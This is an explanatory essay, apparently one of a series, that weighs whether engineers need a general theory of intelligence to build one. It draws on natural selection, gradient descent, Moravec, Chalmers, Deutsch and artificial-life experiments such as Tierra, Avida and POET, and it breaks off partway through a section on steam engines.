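# Does Intelligence Require a General Theory? What Evolution's Search Shows

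## What a general theory of intelligence would be, and how natural selection searches

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how many descendants they leave. As far as anyone knows, it is the only process that has produced human-level minds where there were no minds before. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) traces a line of descent from simple self-replicating molecules, which existed about 3.8 billion years ago, to a brain of roughly 86 billion neurons, with no designer at any stage. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such results "competence without comprehension". A termite colony, for example, builds a mound with a sophisticated ventilation system, though no individual termite understands what it is building or why.

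Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced human brains that could design rockets to carry people to the Moon. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) infer that engineers could also produce intelligent machines through large-scale search, without first having a theory of intelligence. Some critics think the theory has to come first, while others draw a different lesson from the history of evolution. Following the dispute requires some idea of what such a theory would contain.

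### What would count as a theory

A general theory of intelligence would be a compact set of principles that explains how a system produces intelligent behaviour across many kinds of problem. An intelligence test is not such a theory, because it measures the behaviour without explaining what produces it. A long list with a separate trick for every task would not be one either, because it would not be compact.

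A general theory of intelligence would not have to predict every thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), using the example of a car's differential, the gears that let two driven wheels turn at different speeds. Someone who understands the gears can predict precisely how they will turn while they mesh. That person cannot predict what happens once the teeth have worn down, but can tell that the explanation no longer applies.

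Deep Blue and ChatGPT help to show what would count as a general theory of intelligence. Programmers wrote the code for Deep Blue, a chess computer, by hand and can say what each part does, but their explanation covers little besides chess. ChatGPT handles a far wider range of problems. Its engineers know its architecture, but from that they can work out very little about what the individual numbers inside the trained system are for. Their method for making it can succeed without explaining why the resulting system works.

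### Three questions that come apart

The *builder's question* is whether whoever or whatever makes an intelligent system must first have a general theory. The *compactness question* is whether such a theory exists, regardless of who needs it. The *mechanism question* is whether an intelligent system works mainly by one general mechanism or by many special ones. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

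Dog breeding shows why that is a mistake. Darwin wrote in *The Origin of Species* (1859) that the laws governing inheritance were "quite unknown". Breeders relied on the belief that like produces like and bred from the dogs they preferred. According to Aeon's *Dog breeds are mere Victorian confections neither pure nor ancient*, today's great variety of dogs goes back only about 150 years, to Victorian Britain. For dogs, then, the answer to the builder's question is no, because breeders did not need genetics, but the answer to the compactness question is yes, because the laws of genetics existed and could be discovered.

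Researchers at NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, analysed DNA from more than 3,000 dogs of 143 breeds and traced small size to a variant of one gene, IGF1. In Scientific American's *Gene Makes Small Dogs Small*, one of the scientists involved called the gene a "master regulator", but added that nobody could make a 200-pound Chihuahua by swapping it, since several genes act together. Rottweilers carry the small-breed variant and are still large, so other genes can override its effect.

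None of this settles anything about AI, because a breeder starts with a working dog, and making a better dog is a much smaller job than making the first one. But the case does show that succeeding without a theory is not evidence that no theory exists. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that builders need to understand intelligence, but they think people could come to understand it.

### Natural selection as a search

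Natural selection can loosely be called a search because variants arise and some of them persist, though nobody is looking for anything. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, takes the three standard conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (variation), some kinds must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause those different rates (inheritance).

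When all three conditions hold, small advantages spread. Let *p* be the share of a population that carries some variant, say a longer beak in a finch, and let *s* be the fractional advantage in offspring it brings. When *s* is small, *p* grows in each generation by about *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Growth is slow while the variant is rare, fastest when half the population has it, and slow again near the end. By this formula, a variant with a 1% advantage takes a little over 900 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. If chicks did not reliably take after their parents, the share of long beaks would fluctuate instead of steadily increasing.

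Arthur uses a toy model from Richard Dawkins to show how much this building up contributes. A lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and opens at a single 23-letter phrase. Someone who spins every wheel once a second, and keeps nothing from one try to the next, has one chance in 26²³ each time and would wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, it needs 26 tries on average. Even if the wheels had to come right one after another, the wait would then be about 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or ten minutes. Each extra letter in the phrase adds 26 seconds to this cumulative search but multiplies the random guesser's wait by 26. Even a billion random guessers with a billion tries each could expect to hit a phrase of only about 12 letters.

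The lock is easier to search than nature in two ways. It has a fixed target, which natural selection lacks, and it rewards every correct letter at once, whereas half an organ may be of no use to its owner. Arthur's second game, an old word puzzle, addresses the second difference. The player must turn HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be an English word, just as every ancestor of a living animal had to be viable. One route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The two words differ in four letters, but this route takes five steps because the third letter has to become an L before it can become an I.

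A human player picks TELL because it leads towards TAIL. Natural selection can't look ahead, so an intermediate form spreads only if it does well in its own time, regardless of what it might later make possible.

Biologists picture natural selection as movement on a fitness landscape, where each possible genotype (an organism's full set of genes) has a height that represents its reproductive success. Fitter variants spread, so a population tends to move uphill, but only to genotypes that the next mutation or mixing of genes can produce. It can therefore get stuck on a local peak that is higher than everything nearby but far lower than another peak across a valley. Crossing the valley would take several generations of less fit variants, which selection weeds out. Chance fluctuations sometimes carry a small population across. The landscape also shifts as climates change and other species evolve,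 so a peak may not last.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that human engineers could notice when a search was stuck, then make it explore more widely or set it a smooth series of increasingly hard tests. Natural selection had no one to guide it this way, and it had no goal of producing intelligence. Better brains often use more energy and delay maturity. Where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to produce benefits that outweigh these drawbacks. A species with a modest brain can stay at a local fitness peak for a very long time with no loss of reproductive success.

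### Gradient descent

Most recent AI systems are neural networks, which come from a different kind of search called gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers show it examples and measure the gap between its output and the output they want as a single number, the error. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error.

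Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)², so the best value of *w* is 3. Training starts at *w* = 0, where the slope of the error is −6, which means a larger *w* would lower the error. Each step subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, from *w*. The first step therefore moves *w* to 0.6, where the slope is −4.8, and the second moves it to 1.08. The steps shrink as the slope flattens near 3. Training a real network applies the same rule to all its weights at once, usually with a fresh random batch of examples at each step.

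Reducing error by gradient descent is equivalent to climbing a fitness landscape in which lower error means higher fitness. Arthur even classes the method as a form of cumulative selection, while granting the obvious objection that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent uses the slope to choose its direction. How much this and other differences matter is a separate question. Natural selection and gradient descent both proceed by small steps from wherever they are, and neither needs a blueprint of the finished system.

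The engineers still have to understand a fair amount. They choose the layout of the network, the examples, the measure of error and the size of the steps, and some of these choices reflect knowledge of the problem. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of convolutional networks. Their inventors drew on studies of the visual system, and their wiring exploits the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. That is a useful insight about vision, but it falls well short of a theory of intelligence.

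### Outer search and inner learning

Natural selection shaped adult human minds indirectly, by producing brains that learn. The neuroscientist Zador describes an outer loop of evolution, which runs over generations and shapes the learner, and a nested inner loop of learning, which runs within one animal's lifetime. The balance between them varies by species. Spiders can hunt from birth and a colt walks within hours, while humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

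Large brains have too many connections for the genome to list each one. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, start with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome with ample room to list every connection among them. The human genome holds on the order of 10⁹ bits, but a list of the connections in the human cortex might need 10¹⁵ bits or more. Human genes must therefore carry rules for growing and wiring a brain, and development and experience fill in the rest.

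The same team built a small artificial version. One network, acting as the genome, generated the starting weights of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits. The "genome" had about 2,000 adjustable numbers and the larger network about 600,000. With those starting weights alone, the larger network named 94% of new digits correctly, against about 98% for a network with ordinary training. Both loops used gradient descent, so the experiment is evidence about compression but provides little about evolution itself. The stored rules didn't help the network learn to recognise pictures of clothing, and even slowed learning slightly. After training on more varied colour photographs, however, the rules for the network's early layers gave it a head start in reading house numbers. An outer search can therefore store narrower or broader rules, depending largely on the tasks used in the search.

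Zador also likens evolution to learning by reward, with the number of offspring as the reward. This seems to conflict with the claim in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* that evolution had no objective function, or score to maximise. Both descriptions are partly right, because nobody set reproduction as a goal, but differences in reproduction select among variants much as a score would.

### Why forecasters care

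If human-level AI requires a theory that nobody has discovered yet, its arrival date depends on that discovery, and discoveries do not follow a trend that anyone can extend. If search suffices, the date depends on computation, data and steady engineering, which people can measure and project. For example, Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012 that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful.

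A forecaster who believes in search need not expect early results. The same two authors estimated that a straightforward simulation of the nervous systems in our evolutionary past would remain out of reach even after another century of such growth, unless cleverer search greatly reduced the computation required. A failed forecast also doesn't show whether processing power or theory was lacking. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in 1985 both were still inadequate. The two accounts can also be combined, since a partial theory might greatly reduce the amount of search needed.

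There are four main views on what evolution's example implies. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, hold that search is enough, because neither natural selection nor gradient descent needed anyone to understand intelligence. Others hold that a theory must come first. Naval's *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It* argues for this view using a maxim from the physicist David Deutsch, which is also the piece's title. A third group doubts that a compact theory exists. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) leans that way, listing requirements that do not reduce to one another, as does the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who describes many specialised programs bundled together. The fourth view is that evolution was itself a general learning process, so its success is not an example of doing without general principles.

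## The case that search can produce intelligence without a theory

The view that search is enough is at least fifty years old. Hans Moravec set it out in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) while working on computer vision at Stanford, when progress in AI was disappointing. He thought researchers were using machines about a million times too slow for the job, and that the history of animals gave good reason to expect success once machines were fast enough.

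### Moravec's argument from animals

Moravec's main evidence was that intelligence had evolved more than once. He describes our last common ancestor with octopuses and squid as something like a hydra, a double layer of cells with a primitive net of nerves, so their large brains and image-forming eyes arose separately from ours. In one film he cites, an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl several times, returning to its lair between attempts, it wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Crows and ravens, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, can tell how many objects are in a group of up to seven without counting, while people manage three or four.

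Considerable intelligence has appeared on separate branches of the animal kingdom, which would be odd if it had needed one wildly improbable accident. But Moravec concedes that no other species has developed a culture comparable to modern humanity's. So the evidence is that natural selection produced roughly octopus-level intelligence several times and human-level intelligence only once.

Moravec also thinks a search without foresight could get so far because natural selection built animals in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. To put numbers on his reasoning, suppose a device has 12 parts and each part could be any of 10 kinds. Trying every combination takes 10¹² trials. If the parts form four subassemblies of three, and each subassembly can be tested separately, the search takes 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 trials, plus some more to fit the four together. The result will probably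 be clumsier than the best possible device. This advantage in speed disappears if a subassembly is worth nothing until the rest exists, which is the same difficulty as in the HEAD-to-TAIL puzzle.

Moravec concluded that because intelligence arose under such constraints, we should have "great confidence" of matching it soon, much as birds had shown that flight was possible. His revised essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), goes further, arguing that designing something as good as what we find in nature is "not an impossibly difficult task", and that we should not expect to find in nature a device our technology cannot build. This is plainly false of the technology of 1978, since bacteria existed and nobody could build one from raw chemicals. It might be true of the technology people will have eventually, but then it doesn't show when we will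 be able to match natural intelligence.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned critique, though the file carries the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. The writer called Moravec's claim that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions "simply false". He or she saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but thought a computer of 1976 could reach it if somebody programmed it well enough. On this view, the field lacked ideas, and a million-fold increase in power might help but would not supply them.

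### Chalmers's two premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could produce it, we can probably do so before long. By "before long" he means within centuries, assuming no disaster or deliberate decision stops the work. He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution needed no prior intelligence or forethought. People have both, so in principle they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster.

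Chalmers considers the objections that evolution had supernatural help, depended on a history too complicated to repeat, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This doesn't answer the doubters, but most of them must now openly reject the first premise. Dennett (2009) describes one such doubter in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who accepts that natural selection produces adaptations but thinks it could not have produced human minds without the intelligence of a Christian God.

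Luck is a bigger problem. Chalmers notes that someone could deny the revised first premise by attributing human intelligence to extraordinary luck, so the premise holds only if human intelligence was not a fluke. Our existence can't show that it wasn't, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

Chalmers claims only a prima facie case. In 2010 he thought that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) had argued instead that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware. If Moravec was right, evolution's example is encouraging to anyone who can buy enough computers,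 but if Chalmers was right, it shows that suitable algorithms exist without giving much help in finding them.

### The two versions that Shulman and Bostrom separate

Chalmers's argument does not specify how engineers would do the job. Shulman and Bostrom therefore split it into two arguments with different weak points. The *argument from problem difficulty* uses evolution as evidence about how hard the problem is, and leaves the engineers free to solve it in any way they like:

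1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for an evolutionary process.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult to produce.
4. If they do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably produce it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

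In the *argument from evolutionary algorithms*, the engineers run the search themselves. They would use genetic algorithms, programs that make varied copies of candidate solutions and keep the better ones:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for an evolutionary process.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the selection that produced human intelligence.
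4. So genetic algorithms will before long match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence.

"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that most planets with life eventually develop such brains. Both arguments depend on this, so they fail if the evolution of human intelligence was extraordinarily lucky.

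Apart from that shared assumption, the argument from problem difficulty depends on its claim about engineers. Biology doesn't support that claim, so it needs a separate reason to think that human problem-solving, or AI research in particular, is good enough, such as a record of success on comparable problems. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on its claim about computing power. Shulman and Bostrom doubted this claim in 2012 because evolution seems to have used so much computation. They fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, whose premises are easier to defend intuitively but much harder to check.

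Evolution's example matters to people who trust engineers to do what an unguided process does fairly readily, but not to solve just any problem. Someone who expects programmers to solve even problems that blind search would almost never solve will expect human-level AI whether evolution found intelligence easy or hard, so she doesn't need the evolutionary premise. Shulman and Bostrom call the argument "otiose" in that case. The 1976 comments came close to this position, because someone who thinks existing computers need only better programs doesn't need Moravec's octopuses as evidence. Someone who doubts that engineers can match even an easy piece of blind search won't be persuaded by the argument either.

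### A smaller claim

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to support a much weaker claim. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they answer someone who wonders how people could build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence. The questioner assumes that producing intelligence always requires understanding it. One counterexample is enough to refute that assumption, and natural selection provides it.

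Yudkowsky and Soares count gradient descent as another example of search producing intelligence without a theory. The engineers who use it are certainly builders, whereas a critic may say that natural selection is not. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice". Their reply refutes the questioner's rule but is not itself a reason to expect superhuman AI, since a method that has worked so far could still stall.

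### Competence without comprehension

The questioner's rule has a long philosophical history. Dennett (1995), in *Evolution as Algorithm*, quotes John Locke, who argued in 1690 that matter without thought could never produce thought, so a thinking being must always have existed. Darwin's theory removed the need for such a being, and some of his critics saw this. Robert MacKenzie complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's principles, to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to ...". MacKenzie thought this absurd, but Dennett thinks it is correct and restates it as "competence without comprehension".

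Dennett's best illustration compares a lobster trap with the similarly designed sieve that a caddis fly larva makes to collect food from water. There are good reasons for the features of both. The reasons for the lobster trap's features are given in a patent application, but neither the larva nor natural selection ever had the reasons for the sieve's features in mind. Dennett adds that some features of lobster traps may have come from centuries of blind trial and error, so human makers do not always know the reasons either.

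He pairs Darwin with the mathematician Alan Turing. Before Turing, "computers" were people who understood arithmetic, many of them with degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do their calculations perfectly without understanding arithmetic. But the person who designs such a machine may understand arithmetic very well, whereas natural selection understands nothing about what it produces. Only Darwin's example therefore bears on whether a builder can produce intelligence without understanding it.

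Dennett qualifies the idea in two ways. He thinks the claim that a system comprehends nothing becomes less persuasive as the system's competence grows. "Without comprehension" is therefore a safer description of how minds arose than of what a finished mind is like. In his essay *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* he also grants that seeking competence through comprehension is almost always the right approach for human beings. AI engineers, being human, might therefore do best to look for a theory, even though natural selection produced intelligence without one.

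### What evolution had in place of a theory

Natural selection had a signal that separated better variants from worse ones, a supply of variants, the real world to test them in, and a lot of time. An engineer who wants to build intelligence without a theory has to find substitutes for these.

Evolution selected for reproductive success, which was a poor guide to intelligence. Much of the selection in our past acted on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites. Engineers can reward intelligent behaviour directly. They can also skip whole stages of evolution. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy.

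A program can easily generate variation by copying and altering other programs. Engineers can also avoid some of the waste in natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always proved lethal, and that it doesn't use statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations. A search program could record both the lethal mutations and these similarities.

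Providing an environment is harder. Evolution already had a physically realistic one, but simulating one down to the smallest physical details would need an impossible amount of computation. Robots could evolve in the real world, but only in real time, so repeating the important steps of evolution might take millions of years. A less demanding alternative is an artificial world, such as a tournament of simple games or a supply of theorems to prove, designed to reward abstract reasoning over fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. That judgement seems reasonable, but they have not demonstrated it. They list the choice of environment among the things computer scientists still need to explore.

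Time mattered because it allowed an enormous number of trials, and engineers can substitute computing power for it. Moravec's factor of a million came from comparing a 1970s computer with the human visual system, so it concerned the power needed to run something like a brain. Finding such a system by search would require running and testing a vast number of candidates, most of which would fail, so a computer fast enough to run a mind could still be far too slow to evolve one.

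### Possibility and cost

A critic can accept all this and still object that producing intelligence by search may take more resources than anyone has, since an existence proof shows only that something is possible.

Moravec partly answers the question of how much search is needed, because evolution's example gives an upper limit. A process without foresight produced human intelligence on one planet within a few billion years, while also producing every other species. If people can search at all sensibly, they should need less search than that.

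A task can require far less computation than evolution did and still be out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether cleverer search would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and a forecast depends heavily on which it is. Evolution's computation may also not be a sound upper limit. If Earth was the one success among a huge number of planets, a search that works reliably would need enough computation to cover the failures too. The critic is therefore right that evolution alone cannot support a forecast. This does not affect Yudkowsky and Soares's smaller claim, which requires only that search can produce intelligence.

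### Knowing what to select for

Another critic might say that search still requires understanding, because an engineer has to decide what the search should reward. Nobody had to make that decision for natural selection.

The usual reply is that recognising success is easier than explaining it, as dog breeding shows. For his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by what a system does, which a tester can score without knowing how the system does it.

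Search can produce intelligence without a theory only if it uses a good score, because it finds whatever raises that score. A search that rewards good chess may produce something as narrow as Deep Blue. To get general intelligence, the engineer needs a set of tests that no collection of narrow tricks will pass, and choosing those tests takes some knowledge of what intelligence is for and how a system might fake it.

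That knowledge is much less than a general theory of intelligence. An examiner can set a demanding mathematics exam without knowing how a brain does mathematics. Natural selection produced intelligence at least once without anyone designing tests, through survival and reproduction in a varied world, though it took a huge number of trials. An engineer who chooses the tests well may need far fewer, so the understanding that goes into the tests partly replaces computation. The critic has shown that some understanding helps the builder, and may be indispensable in practice, but it need not be an understanding of how intelligence works.

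### What a maker can do without

Natural selection produced human intelligence without first having a general theory of intelligence, so such a theory is not logically necessary to make an intelligent system. This holds however lucky evolution was. Even if only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produced minds like ours, the figure Shulman and Bostrom use for their hard scenario, that planet would still be a counterexample to the claim that the theory must come first.

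The conclusion is only that intelligence can be produced without a theory. Human engineers might still need one in practice, because they have less time than natural selection had and must pay for the environment in which they run their trials. The conclusion also leaves the compactness question open, as the case of dog breeding showed.

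## The case that a theory must come first

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks engineers need a theory of intelligence even though natural selection did not need one. He made the case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in the essay "Creative Blocks", available in abridged form from the Oxford Martin School (2012). Both are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that could think about anything a person can.

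### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch believes thinking machines are possible. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy, and brains are physical objects. So some program for an AGI must exist, as he also argued in Joseph Noel Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, but knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone find it.

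Deutsch thinks an AGI would have to create explanations, which account for what people see by things they can't see. For example, curved space-time explains why apples fall. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people reach such ideas by conjecture and criticism, which means guessing and then looking for faults in the guess. Even a huge number of records of falling apples wouldn't contain the idea of curved space-time, so somebody has to invent it before anyone can test it.

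In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) uses chess to argue that the usual way of making AI can't produce this ability. A chess program has a fixed goal, and every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from restricting its search more narrowly to moves likely to reach that goal. A person can instead play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. A thinker can criticize and change goals like any other ideas. Deutsch concludes that nobody can specify an AGI's correct output in advance, so its builders will need to know how creativity works rather than define a testable objective and train a program to meet it.

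He expects the missing knowledge to be philosophical, and perhaps a single idea. In the Oxford Martin School version, he argues that humans, unlike apes, can create explanations, so the extra information that gives humans this ability must fit into the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore answers yes to both the builder's question and the compactness question.

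Deutsch's sharp distinction between humans and other animals is open to challenge. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked him about a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, which looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replied that inborn programs can produce sensible behaviour in places an animal has never seen, as when a wolf chases a rabbit through unfamiliar trees. He would presumably say the same of Moravec's octopus and its corked bowl. On that view, the repeated evolution of clever animals is not evidence about how hard AGI is to produce.

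The weakest step is from "nobody understands creativity" to "nobody can build it". Deutsch's maxim, "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it", doesn't justify this step, because it implies only that anyone who understands an ability can program it. The claim that theory must come first needs the converse, that anyone who can program an ability must have understood it. Brett Hall, speaking on Naval, moves from the maxim to its converse when he says that we can't program general intelligence because we don't understand it.

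Deutsch's separate reason is that people very rarely find practical solutions to fundamental problems without any explanation of why they work. This is a historical claim, and the steam engine and the aeroplane are relevant evidence.

### Who supplied the knowledge in an evolved program?

Engineers have been evolving programs for decades, and some of the results work well. Deutsch doubts that any of these programs created knowledge. He imagines a graduate student who wants to make a robot walk. The student designs the legs, joints and sensors, then writes subroutines for jobs such as steering around an obstacle. Together the subroutines form a language suited to describing walking. An evolutionary algorithm then starts from a simple program in that language and tests variants of it in simulation. After thousands of rounds the robot walks well, but the student may have supplied all the knowledge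 beforehand, some of it without noticing.

Deutsch's evidence is that such programs always seem to stop improving once they have met the student's aim. He grants that this isn't conclusive, since natural selection also gets stuck on local peaks, and life apparently produced nothing beyond bacteria for about a billion years. So he proposes a test using a robot that already walks in some practical job. The experimenter replaces its program with random numbers, uses the kinds of error its processor really makes as mutations, and simulates as many generations as they like. Deutsch says he is mistaken if the robot ever walks better than it did originally.

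If selection starting from random programs got a robot to walk, that would be impressive, but a failure would mean little. Almost no random program makes a robot take even half a step, so selection would have no partial successes to improve, as with a lock that opens only when all 23 wheels are right. Natural selection, by contrast, produced brains by altering organisms that already worked.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of cases in which evolving programs subverted their makers' intentions, provides some evidence against Deutsch. Karl Sims, for example, rewarded simulated creatures for moving quickly, and some evolved tall bodies that simply fell over. Surprise alone doesn't settle the matter, because people are often surprised by the consequences of their own rules. Cases where programs exploited unknown bugs are stronger evidence, because a programmer who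 doesn't know about a bug can't have supplied the knowledge of how to exploit it.

Credit for a result often belongs partly to the programmer and partly to the search. Without Miracles, in *Evolutionary Computing*, retells Richard Dawkins's experience with a program that drew 14 randomly mutated offspring in each generation. He bred from whichever looked most like an insect and was astonished by the results. Dawkins supplied the drawing rules and selected the offspring, but he did not design the insects.

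Even if the student supplied all the knowledge in the walking robot, that knowledge was about walking. If Deutsch's objection is correct, engineers must contribute more than the word "evolution" suggests, but not necessarily a general theory of intelligence.

### The error-centric version

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) builds on Deutsch and Popper to argue that AGI lacks a theory, not data or scale. He begins with definitions that he offers as conventions, not findings.

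| Term | Thomas's definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Information that helps to cause its own persistence, by copying or retention |
| Explanatory knowledge | Knowledge that comes from conjecture and criticism, supports reasoning about interventions, and accounts for observations by unseen mechanisms |
| Learning | Using signs of error to embed knowledge durably in a system's internal state |
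| Intelligence | The efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge |
| Competence | The ability to use explanatory knowledge to solve problems |
| AGI | A non-biological system capable of creating and improving explanatory knowledge without limit |

On these definitions, natural selection creates knowledge, such as the information in DNA about how to survive, but it has no intelligence because none of that knowledge is explanatory. Many current AI systems have high competence and low intelligence.

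Thomas then compares a language model to a pocket calculator. When engineers set the network's layout, its vocabulary and the amount of text it can take in at once, they also set which functions it can compute. He calls this set of functions its hypothesis space. Training selects from these functions but can't add to them. If the space doesn't include the right idea, more data won't correct the error.

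He next distinguishes watching from intervening. Suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they agree 90% of the time. X might be a coin toss that Y copies nine times in ten, or Y might be the coin toss that X copies just as often. The records look the same either way, so no one can tell the two cases apart by watching longer without some extra assumption about causes. But if someone forces X to be 1, the chance that Y is 1 will be 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

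Thomas argues that probability theory doesn't supply the missing ideas either. Updating on evidence shifts belief among hypotheses that somebody has already proposed. An AGI would have to change its own hypothesis space by inventing new variables and mechanisms. He proposes some structural principles for such a system. For example, a change to one mechanism should leave the others unchanged. But he doesn't claim to have the theory he thinks is missing.

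His point about watching is mathematically sound, but it applies to systems that only watch. Natural selection does more than watch, because each mutation changes an organism and the world then determines how well it does. An AI system that acts and sees the results can get similar evidence.

The comparison with a calculator is less convincing. A fixed computer can run programs that nobody had thought of when engineers built it, and Deutsch's argument that AGI is possible relies on this. What a fixed network can think about may likewise depend on what it can write down and use later. Thomas says an external memory enlarges the hypothesis space, and engineers can add one without knowing how people create explanations. So he gives good reasons to doubt that passive training is enough, but much weaker reasons to think a theory must come first.

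### Why artificial life stalled

Artificial life offers a more direct test, because its researchers try to reproduce evolution itself. *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* describes an approach in which each creature is a separate data structure, and the population's behaviour emerges from the rules for how individuals interact.

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the best-known systems, Tierra, around 1990. He started it with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Copies contained occasional errors, and programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon appeared. They were about half as long as the ancestor and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Then hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray had designed none of these. But such novelties stopped appearing, and later changes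 mostly made existing programs shorter or faster.

Avida, a system from 1993, added rewards for doing logical operations on numbers. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine operations, the hardest of which was to compare two numbers digit by digit and report where they matched. That operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where the researchers rewarded it alone. Selection built a complicated ability that nobody had programmed, but only when simpler abilities were also rewarded. Once a population could do all nine operations, it had little left to gain.

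The environments, which offered few niches, are a likelier reason for these limits than the language of the programs. Avida's instructions can in principle express any computation, so programs far more complex than the ones that evolved were possible. The runs were also tiny compared with the history of life. Deutsch suspects a deeper reason. The genetic code evolved when there were only simple single-celled organisms, yet it can also specify dinosaurs and humans, and he thinks nobody knows what gives it that reach. Hall similarly argues on Naval that evolutionary algorithms have not produced artificial creatures that keep evolving towards greater complexity, so people have not understood natural selection well enough to program it either.

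Later researchers got further by changing what they selected for. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. Robots solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs when they were rewarded for getting close to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when they were rewarded only for ending up somewhere new. This supports Deutsch's suspicion of fixed objectives, but Lehman and Stanley overcame the problem with a different kind of search that needed no theory of creativity.

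Rui Wang and colleagues also evolved the problems. Their system, POET (2019), altered obstacle courses along with the walkers crossing them, kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and moved walkers between courses. It solved some courses that the same training method could not solve when applied to them directly. The first version eventually ran short of new kinds of course, but a 2020 version with a richer course generator was still producing new, solvable courses when its run ended.

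In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried something closer to Deutsch's random start. They filled a computer's memory with short random programs and let pairs of them run together and overwrite each other, without rewarding any behavior. Self-copying programs often arose and took over. These programs were far from able to control a walking robot, let alone think, but the first replicator arose without anyone writing it.

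These results weaken the claim that artificial evolution only returns the knowledge its programmers put in. But none of the systems has come near general intelligence. Researchers made progress partly by working out why earlier systems had stalled, which gave them a partial theory of what keeps evolution going, but not a theory of intelligence.

### What steam engines and aeroplanes required

Both sides of this debate can appeal to the history of engineering. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published, in 1824, the first general analysis of how efficient such engines could be. The laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850.

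Some of the relevant theory came before Newcomen's steam engine. The engine filled a cylinder with steam, then cooled it with water so that the steam condensed and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Scientists had shown in the previous century that air has weight. Historians disagree about how much of this work Newcomen knew, but he could certainly have said what each part of his engine was for.

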